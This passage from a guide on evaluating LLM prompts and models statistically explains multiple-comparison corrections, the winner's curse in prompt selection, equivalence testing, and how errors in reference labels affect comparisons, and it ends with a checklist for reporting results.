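Teams rarely try only one new prompt. If ten new prompts are all as good as the old one, and the team tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40% when the tests are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Signs of Struggle* (2025), for example, makes three comparisons and lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0167. With only two tests the threshold is 0.025, so the split of 0 to 6 above, with a p of 0.031, would not be significant. Testing each of the four relations separately counts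 as four tests.

A stricter threshold doesn't correct the size of the lead. The highest-scoring prompt has probably benefited from luck, so its score tends to be too high, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose the team tries 16 equally good prompts once each on the 200 reports. With the variances assumed above, each score contains about 2.2 points of random error that the other prompts don't share. The highest of 16 such errors is on average 1.77 times as large, so the winner would appear to lead the old prompt by about 4 points even though it is no better. With four prompts, the apparent lead would be about 2.3 points.

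In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in a program that rewrites its own prompt and keeps any version with a higher score. When the program used 16 test items to choose between versions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new items. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the one they would have replaced. The models were small, but the measured gains from two existing prompt optimisers were also too high with 16 items, by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 points for MIPROv2.

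Hu and Tang also point out that McNemar's test loses its guarantee if the team picks the best prompt and then tests it on the same items. The team should choose a prompt on one set of reports and compare it with the old prompt, once, on another. With five runs per report, splitting the 200 reports in half raises the smallest significant lead from 3.3 points to 4.6. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last prompts on 64 fresh items removed the bias on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

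Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, report that the winning prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value on university-level maths and law questions. Part of this gap is probably a real difference in quality, because the reference value is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, and their settings give a prompt that scores 10 points higher only about 11% more weight.

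The same bias affects public leaderboards, which many teams use to choose a model. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that the top score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, is 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than that. By their method, 13 of the 173 models belong to a leading group whose order the test can't determine.

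### No significant difference and equivalence

Suppose the team wants to replace its model with a cheaper one and finds a split of 9 to 15, with a p of 0.31. It can't conclude that the two models are equally good, because a small enough test never gives a significant result, however much the models differ. Here the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +7 points, so one model could easily be 5 points better.

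To show equivalence, the team has to state in advance the largest difference it would accept, called the margin, and then show that the true difference is smaller. The standard method, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests whether the difference is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval from −1 to +7 fails for a margin of 5 points but would pass for 8.

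Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives the number of documents needed for an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero:

N = 6.18 × share of documents with a disagreement ÷ margin²

If the systems disagree on 12% of reports, as in the split of 9 to 15, the team needs about 1,855 reports for a margin of 2 points and about 300 for a margin of 5. Averaging over several runs reduces the number of reports needed. For the two prompts with the variances assumed above, a margin of 3 points requires about 1,370 reports with one run each, but about 385 with five.

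The margin should depend on how much harm an error would do. The team might decide that it could tolerate three more wrong customer lists per hundred reports. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets its margin at 3 points out of 100, partly because human raters typically differ by more than that. If the team waits until after the test and picks the smallest margin that passes, the result supports a weaker claim. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such a margin only as a bound on how large the effect could be.

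A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did significantly better in one language than in the other. The gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the study's 10-point margin, so by its standard the models were equally good in both languages.

Two systems with equivalent scores can make different mistakes. Singh compared two ways of compressing the same model on 1,000 maths problems. Their accuracy differed by 0.58 points, but 9.1% of answers were right only with the first method and 8.5% only with the second. In public results for 1,707 pairs of original and compressed models, the share of items whose verdict changed was typically about five times the difference in accuracy. If the team switches models halfway through its reports, the two halves of the knowledge base may contain different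 mistakes, even if the average quality stays the same.

### Errors in the reference lists

All these tests rely on the reference lists being right. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. At that rate, six or seven of the team's 200 reference lists would contain an error, which is about as many as the six reports by which the new prompt leads.

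To judge the lead, the team needs to recheck the reference lists only for reports where the two prompts' outputs differ. Suppose one reference list in the 0 to 6 split is wrong and the old prompt was right. The split becomes 1 to 5, the lead falls to 2 points, and p rises from 0.03 to 0.22. The person who checks the lists should not know which prompt produced which output, and should check the new prompt's wins as carefully as its losses.

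Label errors matter more as systems improve. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for sorting customer requests, has nine items with disputed labels. These could explain at most nine of a weak system's 125 errors, so they can't account for the gap between it and the best system, which made 11. But two of those 11 errors were on disputed items, which would matter in a comparison with a system that had a similar score.

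Correcting the labels often changes scores more than rankings. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image recognition, more lenient labels raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%, while the order of the 103 models stayed much the same. But rankings can also change substantially. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels in a test of whether models report objects that are not in a picture, and some of the models with the best F1 fell to the bottom of the ranking. For systems that translate questions into database queries, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between rankings before and after correction.

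The way a team makes its reference lists can favour one system. In *CroissantMiner* (2026), a test of extracting dataset descriptions from papers, annotators made the references by correcting output from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A check with references made from GPT-5.4's output instead showed that the original references favoured Sonnet, although the systems ranked in largely the same order. If the team makes its lists by correcting the old prompt's output, the old prompt will probably have a similar advantage.

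The scoring program can affect measured accuracy more than the choice of system does. In a small test on one model, Singh changed only the rule for finding the final answer in the model's text, and accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### What to report

A report of a small difference should state:

- the difference, its 95% interval and the number of documents on which each system alone was right
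- the number of documents, the number of runs and how the runs were combined
- the difference between two runs of the same system
- the test, whether it was one-sided, and the margin for any claim of equivalence, all fixed in advance
- how many prompts, models and fields the team tried, and whether it chose the winner on the same documents
- who made the reference lists, from what starting point, and how many of the deciding ones someone checked again
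- the rules for aligning and scoring entries
- where to find the result for each document, so that others can repeat the paired test
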